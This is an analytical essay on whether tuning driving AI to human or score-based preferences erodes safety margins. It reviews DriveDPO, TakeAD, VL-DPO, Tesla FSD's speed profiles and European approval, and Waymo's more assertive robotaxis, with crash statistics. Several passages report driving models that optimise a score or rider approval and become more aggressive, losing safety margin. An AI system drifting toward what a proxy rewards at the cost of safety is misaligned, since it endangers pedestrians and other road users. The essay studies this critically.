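*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used preference tuning to fix a weakness of imitation training. Suppose a human driver stopped just behind another car. Imitation training typically penalizes a plan equally for stopping two meters too early or two meters too late, although only stopping late might cause a crash.

Their model chooses among 8,192 trajectories, each four seconds long, which the researchers derived from recorded human driving. They scored these with NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real sensor recordings:

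score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress along the route, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A trajectory that scores zero on NC or DAC gets zero overall. Progress and time to collision have equal weight, and comfort has less. The comfort score comes from a rule applied to the car's movements, not from passenger ratings.

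The model first learned to match a blend of this score and similarity to the human driver's path. For the preference stage, the researchers sampled 1,024 trajectories per scene and marked the one with the highest blended score as preferred. Pairing it with the lowest-scoring trajectory often makes the comparison too easy to teach the model much, so Shang and colleagues chose the rejected trajectory from those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. Their imitation-based method rejects the one closest to the human driver's path, and their distance-based method rejects the one closest to the preferred trajectory. Both teach the model to tell a safe path from a similar but dangerous one.

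| Preference pairs | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Naive | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Distance-based | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Imitation-based | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

With imitation-based pairs, the points lost to at-fault collisions fell from 2.1 to 1.5, and the car made slightly more progress. Comfort stayed at 99.9 or 100 throughout. The advantage of imitation-based pairs over naive pairs was 0.7 points. The paper's text gives this advantage as 1.2, but according to its table, 1.2 is the gain over no preference tuning. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be noise.

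In NAVSIM, other road users don't react to the car, so Shang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what happens next, on the 220 simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. DriveDPO completed 30.6 percent of the routes on time and without a traffic violation, against 15 percent for VAD, an earlier model trained by imitation. It also scored higher on efficiency (167 against 158), which measures speed relative to surrounding traffic, but much lower on comfort (27 against 46). The two models differ in many ways, and the paper gives no closed-loop result for DriveDPO without preference tuning, so the tuning may not explain either the safer driving or the rougher ride.

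The paper also makes a more worrying comparison between two versions of the model before any preference tuning, one trained only on human driving and the other only on the NAVSIM score. The version trained on the score did better overall (87.2 against 82.5) because it stayed on the road more often and made more progress. But it lost nearly twice as many points to at-fault collisions (4.7 against 2.4), and its time-to-collision score was lower (88.7 against 92.9). Shang and colleagues describe its behavior as aggressive. A model can therefore lose some of its safety margin even when the score it is trained on penalizes short times to collision. Passenger ratings would protect that margin even less if passengers rewarded speed and didn't notice the risk.

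### Learning from an expert's takeovers

Takeovers are another source of preference pairs, because they show what the model was about to do and what the driver that took over did instead. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collected takeovers in a simulator. The expert that took over was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that is given the exact position of every car and pedestrian. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a possible collision or its steering differed too much from the model's.

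The model first learned to imitate the expert's actions during these takeovers. It then trained on pairs in which the expert's action was preferred and the model's own was rejected, using a variant of direct preference optimization that needs no frozen copy of the model. The researchers repeated the process with new takeovers, and the results improved until the fourth round. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25 to 41 percent, and the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios rose from 37 to 57 percent.

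Preference tuning accounts for only part of the improvement. After one round, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, rose from 61.8 to 63.6 with imitation alone and to 65.9 with imitation and preference tuning together.

In Liu and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, comfort rose slightly, from 20.4 to 22.9, as the car became safer, while efficiency hardly changed. They attribute the model's low comfort score to the braking and swerving needed to avoid crashes, and argue that safe driving often reduces comfort on this benchmark, but their comparison doesn't show that trade-off.

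The paper also includes a small case in which the driving score improved even though infractions got worse. Before the takeover training, the model often stopped and failed to start again, so the researchers added a rule that pressed the accelerator after 2.5 seconds at a standstill if no vehicle was ahead. Timeouts fell by half, and the driving score rose from 56.3 to 61.8. But the infraction score, where 1 means no violations, fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The car also covered more of each route, which gave it more chances to break a rule and probably explains some of the decline.

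Unlike human drivers, PDM-Lite never took over just because the car was too slow. If a company labeled every human action as preferred, as Liu and colleagues did with PDM-Lite's actions, the model would learn from impatient takeovers as well as cautious ones.

### Labels without pairs

Training on preference pairs leaves out most of the trajectories a model proposes. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each trajectory.

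The researchers kept the quarter of the proposed trajectories that were closest to the human driver's path. They scored these on similarity to that path and on the five NAVSIM measures. Because the score adds logarithms, good progress can't make up for a near-certain collision. They labeled high scorers desirable and low scorers undesirable, and used the ones in between to set a reference point. Training makes desirable trajectories more likely relative to that point and undesirable ones less likely.

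The model's NAVSIM score rose from 88.3 to 89.6 after tuning. Chen and colleagues also trained both of the tuned versions they report directly on the scores, so it is unclear how much the preference labels contributed. They tested the model only in traffic that doesn't react to the car, and they plan closed-loop tests.

### Safety that different users share

Rules may be unnecessary if people's preferences already reflect enough concern for safety. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) considered users who differ in what they want, such as speed, but all dislike the same dangers. They proved that a single reward model trained on enough of these users' comparisons will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. The proof requires the penalty for one unsafe moment to outweigh anything else a user could gain over the whole trajectory.

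Adding such a reward model to the goal of a new task worked less well, because the model also learns what the majority happens to want. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the combined reward pulled the system toward that group's goals. Lin and Brown's alternative first learns a set of skills that match different users' preferences, then trains a system to solve new tasks using only those skills. In six simulated control tasks, it reduced safety violations by 97 to 98 percent compared with training on the task alone. It achieved 92 to 93 percent of the task performance of a method given the safety rules.

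The researchers simulated the users and built a large penalty for unsafe behavior into the users' labels. The experiments therefore show that training can recover a shared concern for safety, but not that real passengers' ratings reflect one. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only task performance would have missed the decline.

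### When the preferences come from people

Experiments that use real people's judgments have mostly measured something other than safety. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at Waymo, used a dataset in which human raters had scored three possible trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. The researchers first trained a model to imitate the top-rated trajectory. They then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick the best of 12 proposed trajectories in each scene, and used its choices to create preference pairs. Training on these pairs raised the average rater score from 7.29 to 8.16, slightly more than training on pairs based on the human ratings, which raised it to 8.01.

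Xu and colleagues did not report collisions or distances to other road users. In one of their examples, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The earlier versions hold back, while the tuned model drives on, which the researchers describe as more efficient and human-like. Driving on may be safe, since waiting for someone who has already passed protects nobody. But a rater's score doesn't show whether the model judged the situation better or just left a smaller safety margin.

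*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how the carmaker Li Auto trained a model to drive aggressively. The researchers used drivers' takeovers, sorted into categories such as "too conservative", to find scenes where driving style mattered. They rewarded the model for matching aggressive human driving in those scenes. Five annotators judged that the tuned model matched the requested style at least as well as the original did in 75 percent of test scenes. In one example, the original followed vulnerable road users, while the tuned model used the oncoming lane to pass them.

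The paper says the method maintains safety, and it reports a NAVSIM score of 94.0. But that score is for a model trained without Li Auto's data, so it doesn't measure how safely the aggressive model drives.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a car that learns from its own users. In a simulator, 43 people drove the same rural route several times, using a standard Porsche cruise control and an adaptive version. The standard system never exceeds the speed limit. The adaptive one changed its speed at each point on the route according to how the driver had intervened there before. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with an intervention fell from 55 to 23 percent. Everyone tried the standard system first, so practice may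 explain some of the improvement.

When a driver changes the car's speed with the pedals, the system moves its baseline roughly halfway to the driver's speed. If the car starts at the 100 km/h limit and the driver keeps pushing it to 110, it will do about 105 on the next drive and 107.5 on the one after. Changes made with the speed control carry over in full. Drivers can also teach the car to slow down, but the paper doesn't report whether drivers overall made it faster or slower, nor does it measure crash risk. Either way, a company looking only at satisfaction and interventions would see a clear success.

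### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a driving model on real passengers' ratings and then measured its collisions or safety margins. One may exist, since the research is growing quickly, and companies may have run such tests privately. In the main examples above, the studies that measured safety took their preferences from rules or simulations, while those that used people's judgments or behavior did not measure the tuned system's safety.

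| System | Source of the preferences | What the test measured | Safety of the tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | Safety rules and recorded human driving | Rule-based driving scores | Measured |
| TakeAD | A rule-based program | Closed-loop driving scores | Measured |
| Chen's planner | Safety rules and recorded human driving | Rule-based driving scores | Measured |
| Lin and Brown's system | Simulated users | Task performance and safety violations | Measured |
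| VL-DPO | Human raters and an AI model | Agreement with human raters | Not measured |
| Li Auto's model | Aggressive human driving | Annotators' judgments of style | Not measured |
| Porsche's cruise control | Drivers' interventions | Satisfaction and interventions | Not measured |

Other recent work also uses substitutes for passengers' ratings. *STAGE* (2026) compares maneuvers by an aggressiveness score to reduce the need for human labels. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) tests its method on a simulated passenger. *Drive My Way* (2026) measures both driving performance and how well the car suits individual drivers, but it learns from their driving habits and instructions. These substitutions matter because the method's success depends on how well the comparisons reflect real human preferences, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous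 Driving* (2026) notes.

A simulation in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a real test might find smaller safety margins if passengers wanted speed. The controller learned from invented passengers, but the weight on collision risk stayed fixed and a separate safety check could override the controller. For a passenger who cared only about speed, the shortest time to collision on a drive averaged 1.6 to 3.5 seconds across three versions of the test. For one who also cared about smoothness and motion sickness, it averaged 3.8 to 4.5 seconds. Neither passenger's car crashed.

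The paper doesn't give the times to collision before learning, so it can't show that the margin shrank. Each average also comes from only four drives. In two of the speed-lover's tests, the controller learned almost the same priorities, yet the averages were 3.5 and 1.6 seconds.

A decisive experiment would start with one model trained to imitate human driving and keep an unchanged copy as the baseline. Several hundred passengers would each take pairs of rides, in a moving simulator or on real roads with a safety driver, and choose the one they preferred. Researchers would tune one copy of the model on these choices and another on the same rides with the choices shuffled at random. The copy tuned on shuffled choices would show how much safety margins change from further training alone. Neither copy would train on a safety score or have a separate system correcting its driving, since such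 a score or system could hide the effect of the preferences.

All three versions would then drive through the same simulated traffic, with road users who react and staged emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The researchers would record headway, time to collision, distance to pedestrians and cyclists, and collisions. If headway varied between trips with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about 400 trips per version would be enough to detect a change of 0.1 seconds. If the baseline crashed in 5 percent of the emergencies, detecting a rise to 6 percent would take about 8,000 emergencies per version. A simulator could run that many without hurting anyone, though the researchers would need to check some of the results on a test track.

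The experiment would also need several rounds, with the same passengers returning over months to rate each newly tuned version. The students in Basu's study preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, so the first round might well widen the safety margins. If the margins then narrowed as passengers got used to the car, while the shuffled copy's margins stayed level, that would be direct evidence of drift.

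## Have driver-assistance systems moved toward what drivers like?

Changes to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, offer partial evidence on this question, which no published experiment has settled. Tesla keeps updating the driver-assistance system's software, and regulators in the United States and Europe have documented many of the changes. American drivers have gained faster driving modes, and Tesla has promised them fewer reminders to pay attention. European regulators have pushed Tesla toward slower speed settings. Tesla has rarely explained its reasons for the changes, and there is no direct evidence that any of them made crashes more common.

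### Rolling stops and Mad Max

In the earliest clear case, the less cautious driving profiles in Tesla's FSD let the car roll through some junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if visibility was good, it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In January 2022, after meetings with the US road safety agency NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and switched the function off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

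At 5.6 mph, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in about 60 centimeters, so the danger from anything it had already detected was small. A full stop gives the cameras another second or two to find a cyclist they missed at first. Owners may well have liked a car that rolled through stop signs, since many people do the same themselves. But this is a presumption, because the recall addressed what the car did, not why Tesla built it that way.

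In October 2025, Tesla released Mad Max, the fastest of the preset profiles that replaced the driver's own speed setting. Shepardson reported in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* that some drivers said the mode could exceed posted speed limits, and that NHTSA had asked Tesla for more information. Tesla had just reposted a social media post praising the mode for weaving quickly and smoothly through traffic, which included the line "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." The repost is evidence of how Tesla promoted Mad Max, but not that owners had asked for it.

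Some owners asked for their old setting back. One complained on Electrek that the two gentlest profiles were too slow, and that he could no longer tell the car how far above the limit he was comfortable going. The columnist at Larry's World also objected to losing control over the maximum speed, but he worried about danger and speeding tickets in two of the four profiles he had tried. Two writers are a tiny sample, and Tesla could give a much better answer by publishing how often owners pick each profile.

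### Fewer reminders to watch the road

Tesla has also talked about requiring less attention from drivers. In a 2025 letter, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, questioned whether a new function was compatible with Level 2, where a human must supervise. She cited public promises from that August that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that a release within six weeks would continue a trend toward fewer "nags", or reminders to pay attention. In December, Musk posted that the latest version would let drivers text while using it. EVMagz noted that texting while driving is illegal in nearly all US states.

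Calling the reminders "nags" suggests that Tesla was thinking of drivers who found them annoying. But fewer reminders don't necessarily make drivers less attentive. Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission prompt, and drivers may respond to constant reminders just as automatically. A camera that reacts only when the driver looks away could work better.

Tesla makes a similar case in *Article 39*, its dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators. Tesla reports that on highways, drivers using FSD had 67 percent fewer fatigue events than people driving Teslas manually. It also found that only 2.5 percent of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver to pay attention.

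But 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes is about 13 million. Tesla cites the figure to support its request that the car be allowed to start a maneuver even when it has detected that the driver is distracted. That would remove a check when the driver provides the least safety margin. Waiting for the driver to look up would delay a small share of lane changes by a few seconds.

Other manufacturers have also made supervision less demanding. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, BMW and Ford have European approvals for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's approval covers city streets too. All three systems make driving more comfortable, and the safety of that change depends on whether the driver keeps watching the road.

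### Red lights and school zones

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations that covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most incidents, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. In six of the crashes, the car entered an intersection against a red light, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem.

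These look more like errors than concessions to drivers, since hardly anyone wants a car that waits at a red light and then drives through it. Most of the reports were complaints, which signal a preference for caution. Complaints rose from 44 to 62 by December, though news of the investigation may have prompted some of them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) told Tesla to describe every relevant change to the system and give the reason for each. The answer could show whether user demand played a part. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until April 13, 2026, to answer that question, so the agency was still gathering evidence in the spring. NHTSA has moved a separate investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, to a more advanced stage called an engineering analysis.

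The school-zone case concerns Tesla's robotaxis, not the supervised system that owners use. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency had four reports, none involving a crash or an injury, and has not decided whether to grant the petition. Since these cars have no driver to choose a speed, any speeding would come from Tesla's software or settings.

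| Change or case | Did users ask for it? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling stops | Presumed | Tesla switched them off in 2022 |
| Preset profiles instead of the driver's own speed setting | Some owners objected publicly | In use in the US |
| Mad Max | Presumed | Still offered in the US |
| Fewer attention reminders | Presumed | NHTSA asked Tesla to explain in 2025 |
| Running red lights and entering oncoming lanes | No, owners complained | NHTSA was gathering evidence in spring 2026 |
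| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | No evidence either way | NHTSA is reviewing the petition |

### Does keeping up with traffic make a car safe?

In Europe, a regulator has to approve a system like FSD before customers can use it. The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved FSD for the Netherlands on April 10, 2026, under a procedure for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as those rules require. Other EU countries may adopt the approval while they wait for an EU-wide vote.

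Tesla asked for five exemptions from the UN rules for driver assistance. One would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic. In support, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from its European test driving when the car was above the detected limit and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, going the same way. Tesla then excluded moments at very low speeds, leaving 680. In 98 percent of these, the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

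This result is weaker than it looks. A single nearby vehicle counted as traffic, and a car following another can't go faster than it for long. The sample left out empty roads, where no other car limits its speed. It also included only moments when the car was already speeding, so it can't show how often the car speeds. Tesla says the function corrects for speed limits the car has misread, but it did not restrict the sample to cases where the detected limit was wrong.

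Even a perfect match with traffic wouldn't show that the risk was low. Suppose traffic on a street with a 50 km/h limit is moving at 60. A car braking at 5 m/s² stops in 19 meters from 50 km/h but needs 28 meters from 60. If a child steps out and the driver or the software starts braking 25 meters away, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits the child at 19 km/h, even though it was matching traffic.

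Matching traffic has a benefit, because other drivers will tailgate or overtake a car that is much slower than everyone else. If the car is slow only because it misread a sign, it takes on that risk without any benefit. On a motorway without pedestrians, the benefit of matching traffic might outweigh the risk of going slightly faster. To find out, Tesla would have to compare crashes or near misses on the same roads with the function on and off, but its study compared only speeds.

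### Europe tightens the speed setting

The version that RDW approved in April also let drivers set a speed offset of up to 50 percent above the detected limit. Finland's transport agency gave two reasons for this (Traficom, 2026). Drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads a speed limit, and according to Tesla, a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't.

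Traficom viewed FSD favorably overall and thought it often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it pointed out that the offset also allowed deliberate speeding. The agency reasoned that because speeding is very common in Finland, it might also become very common with FSD. In June 2026, Traficom had not yet decided whether to adopt the Dutch approval.

Other countries disagreed about how much responsibility to leave to the driver. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes a letter in which the Swedish Transport Administration called for Tesla to remove the offset. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains responsible. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, urged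 the EU to reject both the offset and the function that adapts speed to traffic.

Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* that the Brussels group Johanna.be ran a small test in Belgium, driving about 400 kilometers with FSD over three days in July. The car went too fast in 55 percent of the sections with a 30 km/h limit, averaging 44 km/h there. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 7 meters to stop from 30 km/h and 15 meters from 44 km/h. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and tested mostly on slow streets, so its figures describe FSD's driving where speeding puts third parties at most risk, not its driving in general.

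Germany then offered its support on condition that Tesla cap the offset at 10 percent. Its transport ministry accepted that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes smooth traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). In November, RDW approved the lower cap as part of a set of changes that Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). At a 30 km/h limit, drivers can now request at most 33 km/h instead of 45.

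The offset also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An American car, by contrast, keeps the profile from the last drive. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The EU-wide vote may take place on December 15, 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

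There is also evidence of user demand in Europe, but mostly for the system itself. In November 2025, Tesla encouraged its drivers to contact RDW and express their enthusiasm about the approval schedule. RDW asked people to stop and said the messages would not affect the timing. The offset changed because regulators objected and Tesla wanted to win the vote, and there is no sign that owners had asked for a lower limit.

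### How good is the safety record?

Tesla's best evidence comes from North America, where owners with its newest hardware drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in 2025. Tesla compared them with people who drove Teslas manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Depending on the type of road, the rate of major collisions was 40 to 69 percent lower with FSD, and the rate of minor ones was 48 to 59 percent lower. Emergency braking also activated 74 to 84 percent less often. Researchers use frequent events like this, called surrogate safety measures, to estimate the risk of rare crashes.

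Tesla also reports that the collision rate with FSD fell from one year to the next on non-highway roads, whereas drift would raise it. But Mad Max arrived in October 2025, and only about 15 percent of the dashboard's 2025 miles were driven from that month on, so the figures mostly describe the system before that change.

The comparison with manual driving has larger problems, and Tesla admits several of them. Its fleet data do not account for traffic density, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was. Drivers also decide when to switch FSD on, so if they tend to take over in heavy rain or at construction sites, the hardest miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer than it is. Tesla describes the results as observational associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

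The collision rates reflect the human supervisor as well as the software. Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities with trained safety drivers, who took over when the car was about to do something unsafe or illegal. This happened at 7 percent of stop signs and 2.5 percent of traffic lights. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events in these tests, but an owner who had stopped paying attention might not have taken over.

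Tesla's European test fleet drove about a million miles with FSD and had no collisions that Tesla attributed to the system. But Tesla's trained operators drove about two million miles manually in Europe and had none either. These distances were too short to show whether FSD or manual driving was safer. At 95 percent confidence, a million miles without a collision only rules out rates above about three per million miles.

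Independent researchers have criticized a different set of statistics, which Tesla uses to claim that FSD travels more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* explains that Tesla counted only crashes severe enough to set off its airbags, then compared them with a national rate that includes much milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features. Tesla's claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaced every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles.

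The dashboard avoids much of this by comparing Teslas with other Teslas. Exaggerated claims can still do harm, because a driver who believes the car is seven times safer than a human has less reason to watch the road. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) warned NHTSA that such claims may affect how people use FSD.

Regulators told Reuters that they looked beyond Tesla's headline figures. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and checked how Tesla had collected and analyzed its data. By the time RDW published the document in 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". That is encouraging, especially since drivers could still set the 50 percent offset, but RDW does not define the term there. It now requires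 Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. A spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council suggested to Reuters that Tesla give its data to a university so a qualified researcher could check its claims.

### Could a looser system save more lives?

In its application, Tesla argues that the UN rules limit comfort and usability in ways that discourage people from using a system that would make the roads safer. This is its strongest argument for looser rules, and it would hold even if those rules made the system itself somewhat less safe, because even a very cautious system protects nobody while it is switched off.

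To test the argument, let the risk of manual driving be 1.0. If people use a system with risk r for a share s of their driving, their overall risk is:

overall risk = (1 - s) × 1.0 + s × r

The table applies this to one strict system and two looser ones. All the numbers are assumptions.

| System | Risk while in use | Share of driving | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 30% | 0.88 |
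| Looser, slightly less safe | 0.70 | 60% | 0.82 |
| Looser, much less safe | 0.85 | 60% | 0.91 |

The argument works in the second row and fails in the third. If loosening the system doubles its use from 30 to 60 percent, people are better off as long as its risk stays below 0.80. If use rises only to 40 percent, the risk has to stay below 0.70. Tesla would need to know both how much more people would use a looser system and how much riskier it would be. It can't learn the added risk from usage data, since the two looser systems are equally popular.

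The argument also gets weaker each time a company uses it to justify loosening the system. Once nearly everyone who wants the system is using it, further loosening adds risk without attracting many more drivers. If the system is used for 60 percent of driving, raising its risk from 0.70 to 0.80 raises overall risk from 0.82 to 0.88, which cancels the whole advantage over the strict version.

The formula assumes every mile is equally dangerous, but people may use a more comfortable system mainly on quiet highways, where manual driving is already fairly safe. In that case, the benefit would be smaller than the table suggests. It would be larger if the system replaced tired driving late at night. The formula also adds everyone's risk together, so a fall in total crashes could hide a greater risk to pedestrians on a street with a 30 km/h limit.

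Companies can also attract drivers without giving up any safety margin, for example by making the software more capable. FSD mileage on Tesla's newest hardware in North America grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, with a growing share on city streets and other non-highway roads. Tesla credits that shift to a major software release at the end of 2024. Some of the growth in mileage must also have come from new car sales.

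Europe's new cap offers a way to test the argument on real drivers. Suppose owners had used FSD for 30 percent of their driving, and the lower cap cut its risk from 0.65 to 0.60 times that of manual driving. The cap would make them less safe overall only if their use fell below about 26 percent. Tesla could compare how much the same owners used the system before and after the update, though the new name and the publicity about the vote might also affect their use.

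## Did robotaxis become riskier as they became more assertive?

A robotaxi passenger can't set a speed offset or pick a Mad Max profile, so the company decides how assertively the car drives. In 2025, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, made its robotaxis more assertive. Over the following year, their crash rate on city streets did not rise relative to human drivers' rate. But the cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. In the school-bus case, the software had given too much priority to keeping out of other vehicles' way.

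### From polite to "confidently assertive"

For years, Waymo's cars were known for yielding. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how a Waymo would let the other car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. By June 2025, SFist was reporting that the cars would start rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor who studies Waymo's cars, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

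Bindley collected more examples that fall. Two Waymos zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel. Another left a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed the change, telling Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Sightings of odd moves would be weaker evidence on their own, because a fleet this large will make some whatever its software, and people notice more of them once newspapers start writing about it. Waymo does not appear to have published how much closer its cars drive to other people because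 of the change, so its size is unknown.

### Who wanted the change?

Ludwick said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that Waymo could not have scaled up in San Francisco's busy streets without the change. David Margines, another product director, described having to balance obeying every traffic law against getting customers to their destinations in a reasonable time, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*.

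These reasons are hard to separate in practice. A car stuck behind a double-parked van annoys its rider, blocks the drivers behind it and earns less money. One rider, Jennifer Jeffries, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. She now takes them there, although she sometimes thinks "Ooh that was really close". Her continued use signals a preference for the new style but doesn't show that some moments alarmed her.

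There is little evidence that rider ratings themselves shaped the driving. Waymo told California's regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) that learning from riders and community leaders was essential to its work, but that statement is too general to explain any particular change. Rider preference probably contributed, but Waymo's own account gives at least as much weight to traffic and growth. Some of the pressure also came from people outside the car, including drivers stuck behind a Waymo who want it to move and pedestrians in front of it who want it to wait.

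### 271 million miles

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. There were 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage estimates from the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo makes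 no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, which were 82 percent less common for its cars than for human drivers.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing its cars with recent human-driven models. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and its human benchmark excludes freeways.

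Independent evidence is consistent with this, but it covers only the years before the shift that observers noticed in 2025, so it can serve only as a baseline. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

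### Before and after the shift

Waymo combines all its miles in one total, so older results could hide a recent change. The company says that splitting the data by software release would leave too few crashes in each group. But a rough comparison is possible using the running totals that EVMagz reported for June 2025 and those Waymo published later (Waymo; Waymo, 2026).

| Data through | Total driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes |
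|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% fewer | 79% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

Over the first 96 million miles, Waymo's cars had 21 percent as many airbag crashes as human drivers would have had. Over all 271 million, they had 18.3 percent as many. If the human rate per mile stayed the same, the share for the 175 million miles after June 2025 was:

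(18.3 × 271 - 21 × 96) / 175 = about 17 percent

That means about 83 percent fewer airbag crashes after June 2025, compared with 79 percent fewer before. The estimate is based on only about 33 crashes in the earlier period and 47 in the later one, so we can't rule out an increase of up to about a quarter in the crash rate. Waymo's figures imply only three serious-injury crashes in total, which is too few to compare the two periods.

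The latest quarter looks no worse. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 injury crashes avoided through March 2026. The total had grown to 841 by the end of June. The 134 crashes avoided in that quarter are 80 to 86 percent of the number human drivers would have had, depending on how Waymo rounded its figures.

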